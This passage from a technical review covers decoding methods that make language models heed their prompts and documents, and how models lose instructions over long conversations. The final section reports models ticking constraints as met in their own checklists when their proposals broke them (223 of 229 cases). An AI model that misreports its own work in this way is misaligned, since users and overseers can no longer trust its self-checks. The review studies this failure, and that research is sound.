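| p(x \| y) from a model trained in reverse | 32.4% |

The separate models in the last three rows came from the same family and were trained on the same text. For the two ordinary models, changing the direction of scoring accounts for a gain of about five points. This is stronger evidence for the reverse term than a comparison with a single reply would be. Yerram and colleagues note that they mainly tested short questions with long answers. When the prompt is a long document and the output is a short summary, the score may be less informative because most of the document can't be predicted from the summary.

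Reverse scoring was still in use in 2025. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reverse model with 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on mathematics. They used other models to generate 64 solutions to each problem and ranked these by a combined score, the reverse form of the mutual-information objective. On a set of 500 competition problems, QwenMath-7B's accuracy was 78.0 per cent with greedy decoding, 73.9 per cent with a random choice among the 64, and 80.8 per cent with the combined score. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, accuracy rose from 16.7 to 23.3 per cent, but the two AIME papers contain only 30 problems in total, so the gain was two problems.

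One of Yin and colleagues' cases clearly shows prompt neglect. The forward model's top-ranked solution ignored that a download had to restart, and the reverse model gave it a low score. They also prove that their method penalises invented reasoning, but the proof assumes the point in question, that such reasoning makes the problem less probable. They did not report a ranking by p(y | x) alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the reverse term. The method also needs 64 extra runs of a large model for every problem.

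Researchers have also used PMI for purposes other than choosing between finished outputs. To evaluate text, *PromptNCE* (2026) estimates PMI by asking language models for probabilities. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses a related measure to reward individual steps in a model's reasoning. The paper averages its estimates over four versions of the same prompt because they shift with the wording of the instructions.

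## Subtracting the short-context prediction during decoding

Contrastive decoding acts each time the model picks a token, rather than on finished outputs as reranking does. It runs the model twice, once with the full context and once with part of it removed, and favours the tokens that the removed part makes more likely. In effect, it applies the subtraction form of mutual-information scoring to single tokens.

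### The contrastive formula

Write p_full for the prediction from the full context and p_reduced for the prediction from the reduced context. Each candidate token w gets the score

score(w) = (1 + α) ln p_full(w) − α ln p_reduced(w)

and a softmax over the vocabulary turns the scores into probabilities. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 leaves the prediction as it was. An equivalent form is

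p_new(w) ∝ p_full(w) × (p_full(w) / p_reduced(w))^α

A token that is equally probable in both contexts keeps its score, so if the missing text doesn't change any token's probability, the formula has no effect, however large α is.

*Coherence boosting* applies the formula to the conversation in which Natasha has to repeat her name. The model gives "Natasha" a probability of 0.0042 per cent from the recent words alone and 1.7 per cent from the whole conversation, a ratio of about 400. With α = 0.5, the formula multiplies 1.7 per cent by the square root of that ratio, about 20. "Alex" starts slightly higher, at 1.9 per cent, but its factor is only about 2 because the recent words alone already make it fairly likely. After normalisation, "Natasha" has 20.5 per cent and "Alex" 2.2 per cent. Greedy decoding now picks the right name, though sampling would still pick another word about four times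 in five.

The same correction can work even when the right word doesn't start near the top. In a sentence comparing ballad metre with common metre, GPT-2 ranked the second "metre" 13th, with a probability of 0.6 per cent. The correction moved it to first place and raised its probability to 16.2 per cent.

However, the formula can't fully undo prompt neglect. Take the system with 100 prompts again, and suppose the model's prediction is an even mixture of the correct one and the prompt-free one. Sampling after the correction gives:

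| Strength | Reply for this prompt | Stock reply | Reply for another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 30.3% | 40.0% | 29.7% |
| α = 0.5 | 77.9% | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| α = 1 | 96.5% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| People | 60% | 40% | 0% |

No value of α reproduces how people reply. A weak correction leaves many off-topic replies, and a strong one almost eliminates the stock reply, which people often choose. Losing the stock replies may suit a designer of chat systems, but it makes a model less accurate if its purpose is to imitate human text.

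### Coherence boosting on LAMBADA

*Coherence boosting* also applies the correction to LAMBADA, where a model has to guess a passage's last word. The reduced context was the last 3 to 11 tokens. The experiments ranked words by ln p_full minus a penalty weight times ln p_reduced, which gives the same order as the formula above if the weight equals α / (1 + α). Tuning on separate passages set the weight and the length of the reduced context for each model:

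| Model | Plain accuracy | Boosted accuracy | Penalty weight | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 125 million parameters | 47.66% | 66.70% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.6 billion | 64.25% | 77.53% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 62.39% | 77.00% | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 76.58% | 86.36% | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 81.51% | 88.61% | 0.2 | 0.25 |

With the correction, the smallest GPT-2 beat an uncorrected model more than 20 times its size. The best correction shrank as the models grew.

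LAMBADA contains only passages whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone, so subtraction would help even a perfect model of ordinary text. Suppose a whole passage makes "door" 50 per cent likely as the last word and "Natasha" 40 per cent likely, while the last sentence alone makes "door" just as likely and "Natasha" almost impossible. In ordinary text, "door" is the better guess. But LAMBADA leaves out most passages that end in "door", because people could guess that word from the last sentence. Among the remaining passages, "Natasha" is right more often, and subtracting the short-context prediction ranks it above "door". The gains therefore come partly from correcting prompt neglect and partly from adjusting to how the test was built.

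Ordinary text has no such selection, and an appendix to *Coherence boosting* derives when a small amount of subtraction lowers the loss there:

loss(reduced) − loss(full) > average of Σ p_full(w) ln (p_full(w) / p_reduced(w))

The left side is the model's actual gain from the distant text. The right side, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the gain the model would have if its full-context prediction were exactly right. For a perfect model the two sides are equal, so subtraction doesn't help. If the actual gain is larger, the model has given the distant text too little weight. In the 100-prompt example, the actual gain is 2.35 nats and the divergence is 0.98, so a little subtraction helps.

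The best α for GPT-2 Large was about 1 on LAMBADA but only 0.05 to 0.1 when the model continued ordinary web articles, with the last 32 or 64 tokens as the reduced context. On the articles, an α of 0.1 raised the share of long-dependent tokens under nucleus sampling from 3.62 to 3.95 per cent, close to the 4.03 per cent in human writing. The two values of α aren't strictly comparable, because the LAMBADA value maximises correct guesses and the other makes the text statistically similar to human writing. Still, the difference suggests that much of the gain on LAMBADA came from how its passages were selected.

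In one pair of samples, the prompt was a sentence about a doctoral student who measured dinosaurs' limbs to estimate their speed. Without the small correction, the generated article moved from limbs to the weight of internal organs and then to hunting in packs, whereas with it the article mostly stayed on limb length and diet.

### Removing a document or the whole prompt

Later methods use the same formula but remove different parts of the context. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding, which removes a document and keeps the question and the output so far. In the paper's example, the document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that Argentina has won twice, which was true when its training data ended. Without the document, "two" is even more likely, so the subtraction lowers its score.

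They tested the method on Natural Questions, where a document contains the answer, and on NQ-Swap, where someone has replaced the answer in the document with a different name. A third test, MemoTrap, asks for a well-known saying with an unusual last word, such as "Better late than early". They used α = 1 for these tests and 0.5 for summaries:

| Test | LLaMA-30B | FLAN-T5 11B |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, exact answers | 9.6 → 37.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 |
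| Natural Questions, exact answers | 23.8 → 34.0 | 85.5 → 82.5 |
| MemoTrap, correct endings | 25.8 → 50.6 | 82.0 → 88.7 |
| News summaries, ROUGE-L | 25.8 → 31.8 | 25.4 → 27.1 |

FLAN-T5 had already been instruction-tuned (trained further on examples of tasks and their solutions) and had much less room to improve. Its score fell on Natural Questions, which was part of that training. LLaMA-30B, which had no instruction tuning, improved by 10 points even where the document agreed with the facts, so some of its gain may come from better-formed answers.

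In the question-answering tests, the output prefix is unlikely to displace the document, because the answer is only a few words long. The document competes instead with the question and with facts the model memorised in training, as it probably did in the system of Krishna and colleagues. This may explain why the two methods depend differently on model size. Shi and colleagues found that the gain on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap grew with size in a family of models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, whereas the best correction on LAMBADA shrank with size. Larger models seem to use distant text better, but they have also memorised more facts that can compete with it.

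Classifier-free guidance, which image generators use to make a picture match its description, removes more of the prompt. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to language models. In the paper's basic version, the reduced context keeps only the output so far and the last token of the prompt, so p_reduced is almost exactly the prompt-free prediction. The paper's guidance strength γ equals 1 + α.

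With γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 73.6 to 81.3 per cent, though the objection about selected passages applies here too. On SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 66.3 to 75.4 per cent. But on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, it fell from 56.0 to 52.7 per cent, and all three larger LLaMA models also lost accuracy. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, all 15 models in the comparison did worse, and Sanchez and colleagues could not explain why.

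A second version replaces part of the prompt instead of deleting it. Chat systems usually place general instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question. Sanchez and colleagues changed the standard system prompt of GPT4All, a small chat model, to ask for a particular kind of response, such as a sad or enthusiastic one, and used the unchanged version as the reduced context. The subtraction then isolates the effect of the new instruction. At γ = 3, people comparing the guided response with the ordinary one gave it 75 per cent of votes for following the system prompt and a near-even 52 per cent for relevance to the user's question. From γ = 4 upwards, relevance declined.

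This test is closer to prompt neglect in long text than the question-answering tests are, because the model has to maintain a style for the whole response. But the voters compared complete responses, so it is unclear from the result whether guidance prevented drift or only made the style stronger from the first word.

### Over-correction

Subtraction can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. It favours tokens that the document makes more likely, so an answer the model already predicts without the document gains little. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 both with and without the document. A wrong answer that appears in the document has a probability of 0.05 with it and 0.0005 without it. At α = 0.5, before normalisation, the correct answer's score stays at 0.8 and the wrong answer's rises to 0.5. At α = 1, the wrong answer's score rises to 5, well above the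 correct answer's 0.8.

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, measured this effect in six open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With α = 1, context-aware decoding raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted what the models had memorised, and lowered them by 2.1 points on passages that stated the truth. At α = 2, the loss on truthful passages grew to 7.7 points. When asked who plays Zooey in a film, given a passage that read "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice", Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with ordinary sampling but answered "Zooey Rice" with context-aware decoding.

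Part of the problem is what the reduced context leaves out. When context-aware decoding removes a passage, it also has to remove the instruction to answer from that passage. Lee and colleagues separated the two by replacing one at a time, which keeps the format of the prompt intact:

score(w) = ln p + γ_D (ln p − ln p_D) + γ_E (ln p − ln p_E)

Here p is the full-context prediction for w, p_D is the prediction under an instruction to ignore the passage, and p_E is the prediction when the passage is replaced with one from another question. Replacing the passage lowered the log probability of the model's answers about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction. The instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's memory, so a large γ_D does little harm to answers the model has already memorized. With γ_D = 1 and γ_E = 0.5, scores rose by 7.2 points on contradictory passages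 and by 0.8 on truthful ones.

The experiment also tested whether such gains come simply from sharpening the distribution. The factor 1 + α sharpens it much as a lower temperature does, and Sanchez and colleagues had found that guidance reduced the distribution's entropy. When Lee and colleagues only lowered the temperature, scores rose by just 0.2 points on both kinds of passage.

Another remedy is to subtract only when necessary. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) studied cases where a model answers correctly without a passage and the passage adds nothing new. For example, a model correctly answered that Michael Gambon played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage contained the same fact. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the actor who had died.

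At every token, the method chooses between the predictions with and without the passage. It uses the prediction without the passage if the two are similar and that one is confident. Otherwise it uses the prediction with the passage, provided that its top token has a clear lead. It subtracts only if neither condition holds, which happened for 1 to 2 per cent of tokens. On four sets of 100 questions, removing the subtraction changed accuracy by at most one point, so choosing the right prediction mattered far more in these tests than subtracting one from the other.

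But the method mostly avoids harm and does little to correct neglect. If the model neglects its passage, the prediction with the passage is already wrong, so choosing it does not help. Lee and colleagues found that, averaged over the two kinds of passage, the method scored only about 0.2 points above ordinary sampling, while plain context-aware decoding scored 2.9 points above it.

### TaBoo

TaBoo, short for "targeted boosting", also leaves most tokens alone. Vakilian and colleagues built it on their detector for positions that need long context. It compares the full-context prediction with the prediction from the last 32 tokens, after nucleus filtering with p = 0.9, and then takes these steps:

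1. If the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two predictions is at most 0.1225, sample from the full-context prediction unchanged.
2. Otherwise, select every token in the full-context nucleus whose probability is more than 0.05 higher with the full context than with the short one.
3. Multiply the probabilities of the selected tokens by a constant λ.
4. Rescale all probabilities to sum to one, apply the nucleus filter again and sample.

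Suppose a model assigns "John" a probability of 0.35 and "Mary" 0.30 when it sees the full context, but 0.36 and 0.05 when it sees only the last 32 tokens. Only "Mary" qualifies for the boost. With λ = 2, the probability of "Mary" rises to 0.46 and that of "John" falls to 0.27.

The selection uses the difference between two probabilities, whereas the contrastive formula uses their ratio. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a ratio of 100, but it is still very unlikely and the rise may be noise. Vakilian and colleagues compared the two criteria on 5,153 LAMBADA passages. When they required a difference of at least 0.1, the selected words were all wrong in 9.5 per cent of passages. With the ratio, that figure was at least 20 per cent at every threshold they tried.

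This caution prevents TaBoo from helping when the model makes very little use of the earlier text that supports a word. The full conversation raised the probability of "Natasha" by only 1.7 percentage points, well below the required five, so TaBoo would leave it unchanged.

Vakilian and colleagues tested TaBoo on questions about stories (NarrativeQA), questions that require facts from several passages (HotpotQA), and questions about long documents from various fields (MultiFieldQA). The models drew five answers to each question with nucleus sampling. This table gives the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. "Uniform" is context-aware decoding with α = 0.5 at every token:

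| Model and test | Plain | Uniform | TaBoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, NarrativeQA | 16.1 | 22.5 | 24.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, HotpotQA | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, NarrativeQA | 24.0 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, HotpotQA | 29.2 | 27.7 | 33.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, MultiFieldQA | 19.9 | 18.8 | 21.9 |
| Mistral-7B, NarrativeQA | 25.7 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 33.0 | 35.9 | 37.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MultiFieldQA | 20.6 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
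| Qwen2-7B, NarrativeQA | 33.6 | 36.6 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, HotpotQA | 59.4 | 59.3 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, MultiFieldQA | 31.1 | 30.6 | 32.3 |

TaBoo beat plain sampling in all 11 comparisons and uniform subtraction in 10. Uniform subtraction did worse than plain sampling in five of the 11, although one of those losses, for Qwen2-7B on HotpotQA, was only 0.1 points. The MultiFieldQA results are weak evidence because the test has just 150 questions and the differences are about as large as the standard errors.

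How well uniform subtraction works depends heavily on the set-up. On one-sentence summaries of XSum news articles, Vakilian and colleagues found that it cut LLaMA-3-8B's F1 score from 18.4 to 12.0, while TaBoo raised it to 20.7. But Shi and colleagues had used the same α on the same dataset, and uniform subtraction improved ROUGE-L for all eight of their models. Vakilian and colleagues caution against treating their summary scores as a direct comparison of the two methods. Their results are better evidence that TaBoo improves on plain sampling than that uniform subtraction is generally harmful.

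### Fluency, strength and cost

The short-context prediction contains most of a model's information about grammar, so subtracting too much of it makes the output less grammatical. *Coherence boosting* tested this with the dialogue model DialoGPT, using only the reply, without the preceding conversation, as the short context. A penalty weight of 0.3 raised the BLEU-4 score from 1.72 to 3.53 and made the replies much more varied. At 0.7, the score fell to 0.94. The replies used even more words related to the conversation, but they were more often ungrammatical and sometimes contained invented words.

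One safeguard is to apply the formula only to tokens that the full-context prediction ranks highly. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Posterior Salience Attenuation in Long-Context LLMs with Positional Contrastive Decoding*, recommend the top 20 to 30. In a task that required finding a value in a long list, the right token usually ranked among the top eight even when the model answered incorrectly, so the restriction rarely excluded it.

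Their reduced prediction also differs from the others in keeping all of the text. They change the model's position encoding so that attention falls off faster with distance, which makes the prediction depend more on nearby text. For a version of Llama-3-8B adapted to long inputs, accuracy on the look-up task rose from 72 to 79 per cent at 8,000 tokens and from 52 to 55 per cent at 16,000. The average over seven sets of questions about long documents rose only from 26.0 to 26.9.

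Strong guidance also reduces variety. Sanchez and colleagues had a 350-million-parameter model write 100 programs for each of 164 tasks. At γ = 1.1, the chance that a single program worked rose from 11.0 to 11.8 per cent, but the share of tasks with at least one working program fell from 22.0 to 20.1 per cent. At γ = 2, both figures fell below their unguided levels, to 8.6 and 17.6 per cent.

The best penalty weight varies by task. On 15 multiple-choice tests in *Coherence boosting*, it ranged from −0.16 to 1.91 for the largest GPT-3. A negative weight adds some of the short-context prediction instead of subtracting it. With weights tuned for each test, average accuracy rose from 59.6 to 66.7 per cent. GPT-2 XL's summaries were best at 0.5 on one collection of news articles and at 0.1 on XSum, where a weight of 0.5 made them worse than no correction. Tuning the weight this way requires examples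 with known answers, which a user may not have.

Computing the second prediction also takes time. When the reduced context is nearly as long as the full one, the computation roughly doubles. Lee and colleagues' method, which uses two reduced contexts, took 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling. Sanchez and colleagues compared guidance with using a model twice the size, which needs a similar amount of computation. They found no significant difference on five of nine tests, and each option did better on two of the other four.

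A short reduced context takes less computing time. Vakilian and colleagues found that their 32-token prediction added 6 to 8 per cent to that time when the full context was 6,000 tokens. When the full context was 100 tokens, it added more than 90 per cent, so it saves little time near the start of a story with a short premise. All these methods also need the model's probabilities for many tokens. Tao and Agrawal could not run them on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's interface doesn't provide those probabilities.

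Training can remove the need for the extra run. In a procedure described in an appendix to *Coherence boosting*, GPT-2 Large writes short texts and then learns to match its own boosted predictions. After 32 training steps, which took a few minutes, long-dependent tokens made up 4.16 per cent of its output, slightly more than in human text. But sampling from the original model at temperature 0.9 gave 4.15 per cent and nearly the same results on the other measures. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training improved the model's use of distant text more than lowering the temperature would.

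### Query shortcuts in chain-of-thought

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The answer should follow from that reasoning, but the model can also guess it directly from the question. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (Yamaguchi, 2026) calls this guess a query shortcut and uses the contrastive formula to mitigate it. The full context is the question with the written reasoning, and the reduced context is the question alone. Subtracting with α = 1 therefore favours answers that the reasoning makes more likely.

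The main test gave Qwen3-8B three kinds of reasoning for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Reasoning before the answer | Ordinary decoding | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 89.16% | 89.91% |
| A correct reference solution | 94.93% | 95.82% |
| A solution to a different problem | 43.35% | 27.79% |

With ordinary decoding, the model solved 43 per cent of the problems even when the reasoning belonged to another problem, so it must have relied on the question. Contrastive decoding reduced this to 28 per cent, which is evidence that answers depended more on the reasoning. It also means that irrelevant reasoning led the model to more wrong answers.

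Yamaguchi also classified the model's own reasoning on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems as correct or incorrect. Ordinary decoding gave a wrong answer after correct reasoning in 33 cases, and contrastive decoding corrected 10 of them without making any right answers wrong. When the reasoning was incorrect, it corrected none of the 110 wrong answers. GSM8K therefore left little room for improvement. Accuracy rose by about two points on three other tests, and from 17.2 to 27.6 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. But 17.2 per cent is very low for a model that solves 89 per cent of GSM8K, so part of that gain may come from how the model states its final answer.

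Here the distant prompt (the question) displaces the model's own recent output (its reasoning), which is the reverse of what happens in the story about the queen. The same formula works in both cases because it strengthens the influence of whatever the reduced context leaves out. If a long chain of reasoning has drifted away from the question, this version would make the answer follow that reasoning more closely.

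## Loss of instructions in long conversations and long reasoning

Developers train chat models to follow instructions. But every reply in a conversation becomes part of the context for the next one, so each instruction competes with more and more other text. Tests from 2026 show that recent models still lose instructions as a conversation goes on, though some lose far fewer than others. Explaining away seems to cause only part of the loss.

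### How recent models do

Several of these tests use a design from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), which splits complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user reveals one message at a time. In one school problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The right answer is 5 hours, but a model that answers before the message about melting arrives will give 3 hours.

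Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, applied this design to five models and 627 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. When the instruction arrived in pieces, the average score on a scale of 0 to 100 fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, still had a large drop, though its score fell less than that of GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest drop.

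Not every model has this problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that retrieve documents by spreading questions over a conversation, and at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. Some other systems lost accuracy as soon as the question was reworded as separate clues, so the conversation itself did not cause that loss.

These tests measure how well a model assembles an instruction from pieces. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep following an instruction they received in full. It ran 50-turn conversations with eleven models, ten of them open-weight, using constraints from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns". When the user gave one constraint in the first message, the share of replies that met it fell by an average of 26 per cent between the first and last turns. For the best model,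 Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by no more than 12 per cent. When the user added constraints one at a time, up to three, the average fall was 63 per cent, and Gemini's was 40 per cent.

Part of the decline may have a simpler cause. When a conversation exceeded a model's context window, the test kept only the most recent text, which could exclude the first message.

### Instruction drift and attention

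The first explanation researchers proposed was attention. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One prompt was "Always reply in French". To measure how well a chatbot still followed this prompt in a given round, they replaced the other chatbot's message with a fixed question and ran a language detector on the answer.

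In 200 conversations with another chatbot, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less and less as the conversations went on. It also gradually began to follow the other chatbot's system prompt, which it could only infer from that chatbot's messages. The drift occurred even when the other chatbot had no system prompt, so it didn't require a competing instruction.

They then measured attention to the system prompt in one head of a smaller LLaMA model. The prompt's share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention had been divided equally over the text, the share would have declined smoothly. They suggest a geometric reason for this pattern. Under simplifying assumptions, the vectors of the model's own text stay close to those of the system prompt, while the vectors of another speaker's words can point in new directions.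 If so, the other speaker's text displaces the instruction more than the model's own output does. This would differ from a story that drifts from its premise, where the model's own output displaces the premise.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* also attributes the drift to the shrinking share of attention, but it says the share shrinks because the context grows longer, regardless of the dialogue's pattern. The flat stretches within replies don't fit that account well. The 2024 measurements show only that drift and falling attention occur together.

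To test the link, Li and colleagues boosted attention to the system prompt. Their method, split-softmax, changes the prompt's share of attention from π to

π^k, with k between 0 and 1

and scales down the rest so that the total remains one. With k = 0.5, a share of 10 per cent becomes 32 per cent. They compared it with two other remedies, repeating the system prompt before the user's messages and classifier-free guidance. Since all three can damage a model's other abilities, they compared them at similar losses of accuracy on MMLU exam questions. Overall, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as the other two did.

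The pattern over time supports the attention account less well. Split-softmax worked better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later. If low attention to the original prompt were the main problem, split-softmax should have had its greatest advantage in the later rounds, because a fixed k multiplies a small share of attention by more than a large one. Guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly in long conversations. But the comparison used only five system prompts.

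Canaverde and colleagues provide a stronger test, because in some of their conversations the user replaced the constraint every 10 turns. At turn 41, models followed the new constraint about as well as they had followed the first one at turn 1. The conversation was 40 turns longer by then, so length alone cannot explain the failures. Dilution alone cannot explain them either, because with equal attention scores a new instruction gets the same small share of attention as an old one. The models seem to have been affected by how much of the conversation came after the instruction.

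After each replacement, accuracy fell faster than it had after the first turn. One possible reason is that the conversation now contained many replies that did not follow the new constraint, so a model that imitates its earlier replies would tend to break that constraint. Canaverde and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Evidence from speech also counts against the attention account. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) examined how well audio models remember the sound of an earlier turn. In Qwen2.5-Omni, attention to the relevant turn relative to other turns did not fall as the conversation grew, and it did not correlate with accuracy. Attention was no more spread out in failed cases than in successful ones.

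### Repeating the instruction at the end

If the instruction were merely too far back, repeating it in the last message should solve the problem. Laban and Hayashi tried this with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on four tasks:

| How the instruction arrives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| As a list of pieces, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
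| The same, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| The same, with one full repetition at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The full repetition at the end recovered 44 per cent of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52 per cent for GPT-4o. Some of this recovery may be unrelated to distance, because the extra message also gave the model another attempt.

Repetition recovered only part of the loss. Even when the last message contained every piece of the instruction, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it received only a single message listing the pieces. The difference must come from the earlier conversation. The length of that conversation is an unlikely cause, since in a smaller experiment both models became much less reliable as soon as an instruction was spread over two messages.

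Laban and Hayashi instead blame early wrong assumptions. They found that models often propose a full solution before they have all the information, then rely on it too heavily. Average scores fell by 39 per cent across all 15 models in their main experiment. When they ran each conversation ten times, the near-best result for an instruction fell by only 16 per cent, but the gap between near-best and near-worst more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but an early mistake could make the final result much worse.

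This resembles explaining away in one respect. Later replies usually agree with earlier ones, so an earlier answer predicts the next one well and can displace what the user has said since. But the displaced message is often more recent than the answer that displaces it. In the snowball problem, the message about melting comes after the model's answer of 3 hours, so nearby text is not displacing distant text.

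The table also suggests that collecting all the requirements and starting a new conversation is a practical remedy. Across the 15 models, performance was 95 per cent of the original when a single message listed all the pieces. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* likewise found that consolidating the conversation fully closed the gap for some retrieval methods. Repeating everything in the existing conversation is less effective, and a program can't wait until the last message to do it because it can't identify that message in advance.

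### Replacing the model's own replies

Removing a model's earlier replies is the most direct way to test whether they cause the loss of instructions. In the 2026 experiment, Li and colleagues kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again.

The average score across 2,973 conversations rose from 55.0 to 57.7, so removing the replies recovered only about a seventh of the average loss of about 18.6 points. The net gain was small because large gains and losses partly cancelled out. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell by 13.3 points on writing code, probably because later code often builds on earlier code. On tasks with right or wrong answers, the neutral text turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

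The replacement also made the conversation much shorter, which alone could have raised the score. To check this, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In the 264 conversations with this control, the long replacement raised the score by 6.8 points and the short one by 6.9. The benefit therefore came from removing the replies' content rather than from shortening the text.

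They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. The final result improved for 31.5 per cent of the replies, stayed the same for 57.6 per cent and got worse for 10.8 per cent. Some improvement was likely by chance, because they had selected conversations with poor results. To control for this, they compared each edited version of 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B against a new run that kept the original reply. The edit still added 8.5 points on average.

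The distance between the replaced reply and the end of the conversation made almost no difference. If the most recent text were displacing the instruction, replacing the last replies should have had the largest effect. Early wrong assumptions fit the result better, because a reply that contains one can do harm anywhere in the conversation.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for the same problem in real conversations. In one example, a user asked for code that uses UMAP, a technique for reducing complex data to a few dimensions, and later asked for a different technique, t-SNE. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. Without its earlier reply in the context, it wrote correct code. A language model used as a judge flagged errors or habits carried over from earlier replies in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2.

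They replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length in 96 of these cases, and the judge found no carried-over errors in the new replies. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they did not rerun the flagged cases with the original history, so some errors might have disappeared anyway, and because a model cannot carry over a bug from code that is no longer there. The test does show that these errors depend on the content of the earlier replies, not just their length.

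Deleting all of a model's earlier replies goes too far, because many of them are useful. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better, in part because models then repeated less of what they had already written. They also trained a small program to include earlier replies only when the model needs them. This kept over 99 per cent of the performance of always including them, with 87 per cent of the tokens.

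### Later requests that conflict with the first

A user's later messages can also make a model depart from the original instruction. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, such as a limit on resources. The models wrote a proposal and revised it over six turns. In one condition, the user only said "Continue." In another, the user made requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component".

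After each of the first five turns, a separate request asked the model to restate the constraints. This shows whether the model could still retrieve them, and it nearly always could. Many proposals nevertheless failed to meet them. The table gives the share of final proposals under pressure that broke or stretched at least one constraint although the model had restated the constraints correctly:

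| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The failure rate depends heavily on the judge, and in most of the failures that Opus found, the proposal stretched a constraint rather than broke it. Human raters looked for clear violations and found them in 7.7 per cent of proposals written in a single turn and 36.6 per cent of those written under pressure. GPT-5.4's results barely changed between the two conditions, so the decline is not inevitable.

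The models had not forgotten the constraints, but explaining away does not require forgetting. The "Continue" condition is a better test because it has the same number of turns, but the user makes no requests that conflict with the constraints. Adherence was 0.33 points higher there than under pressure, on a scale of 0 to 4, and only slightly below the single-turn level. Conflicting requests therefore caused most of the drop in adherence.

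The timing supports this conclusion. Kruthof scored every turn for two of the models. GPT-5.4's score stayed steady, while almost 90 per cent of the decline in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score came at the second turn, when the user first applied pressure. A gradual build-up of the model's own text would not produce such a sudden drop. The longest conversation also filled only 6.3 per cent of the model's context window.

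Reminders had mixed effects. When the user asked the model to go back over the brief after the second and fourth turns, the failure rate fell from 55.4 to 36.0 per cent for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4 to 92.1 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, and it stayed at 25.0 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Checking the proposal against the brief separately is safer than relying on the model's own checklist. In 229 cases across five of the models, the checklist included a constraint that the proposal did not meet, and in 223 of those cases the model marked the constraint as met.

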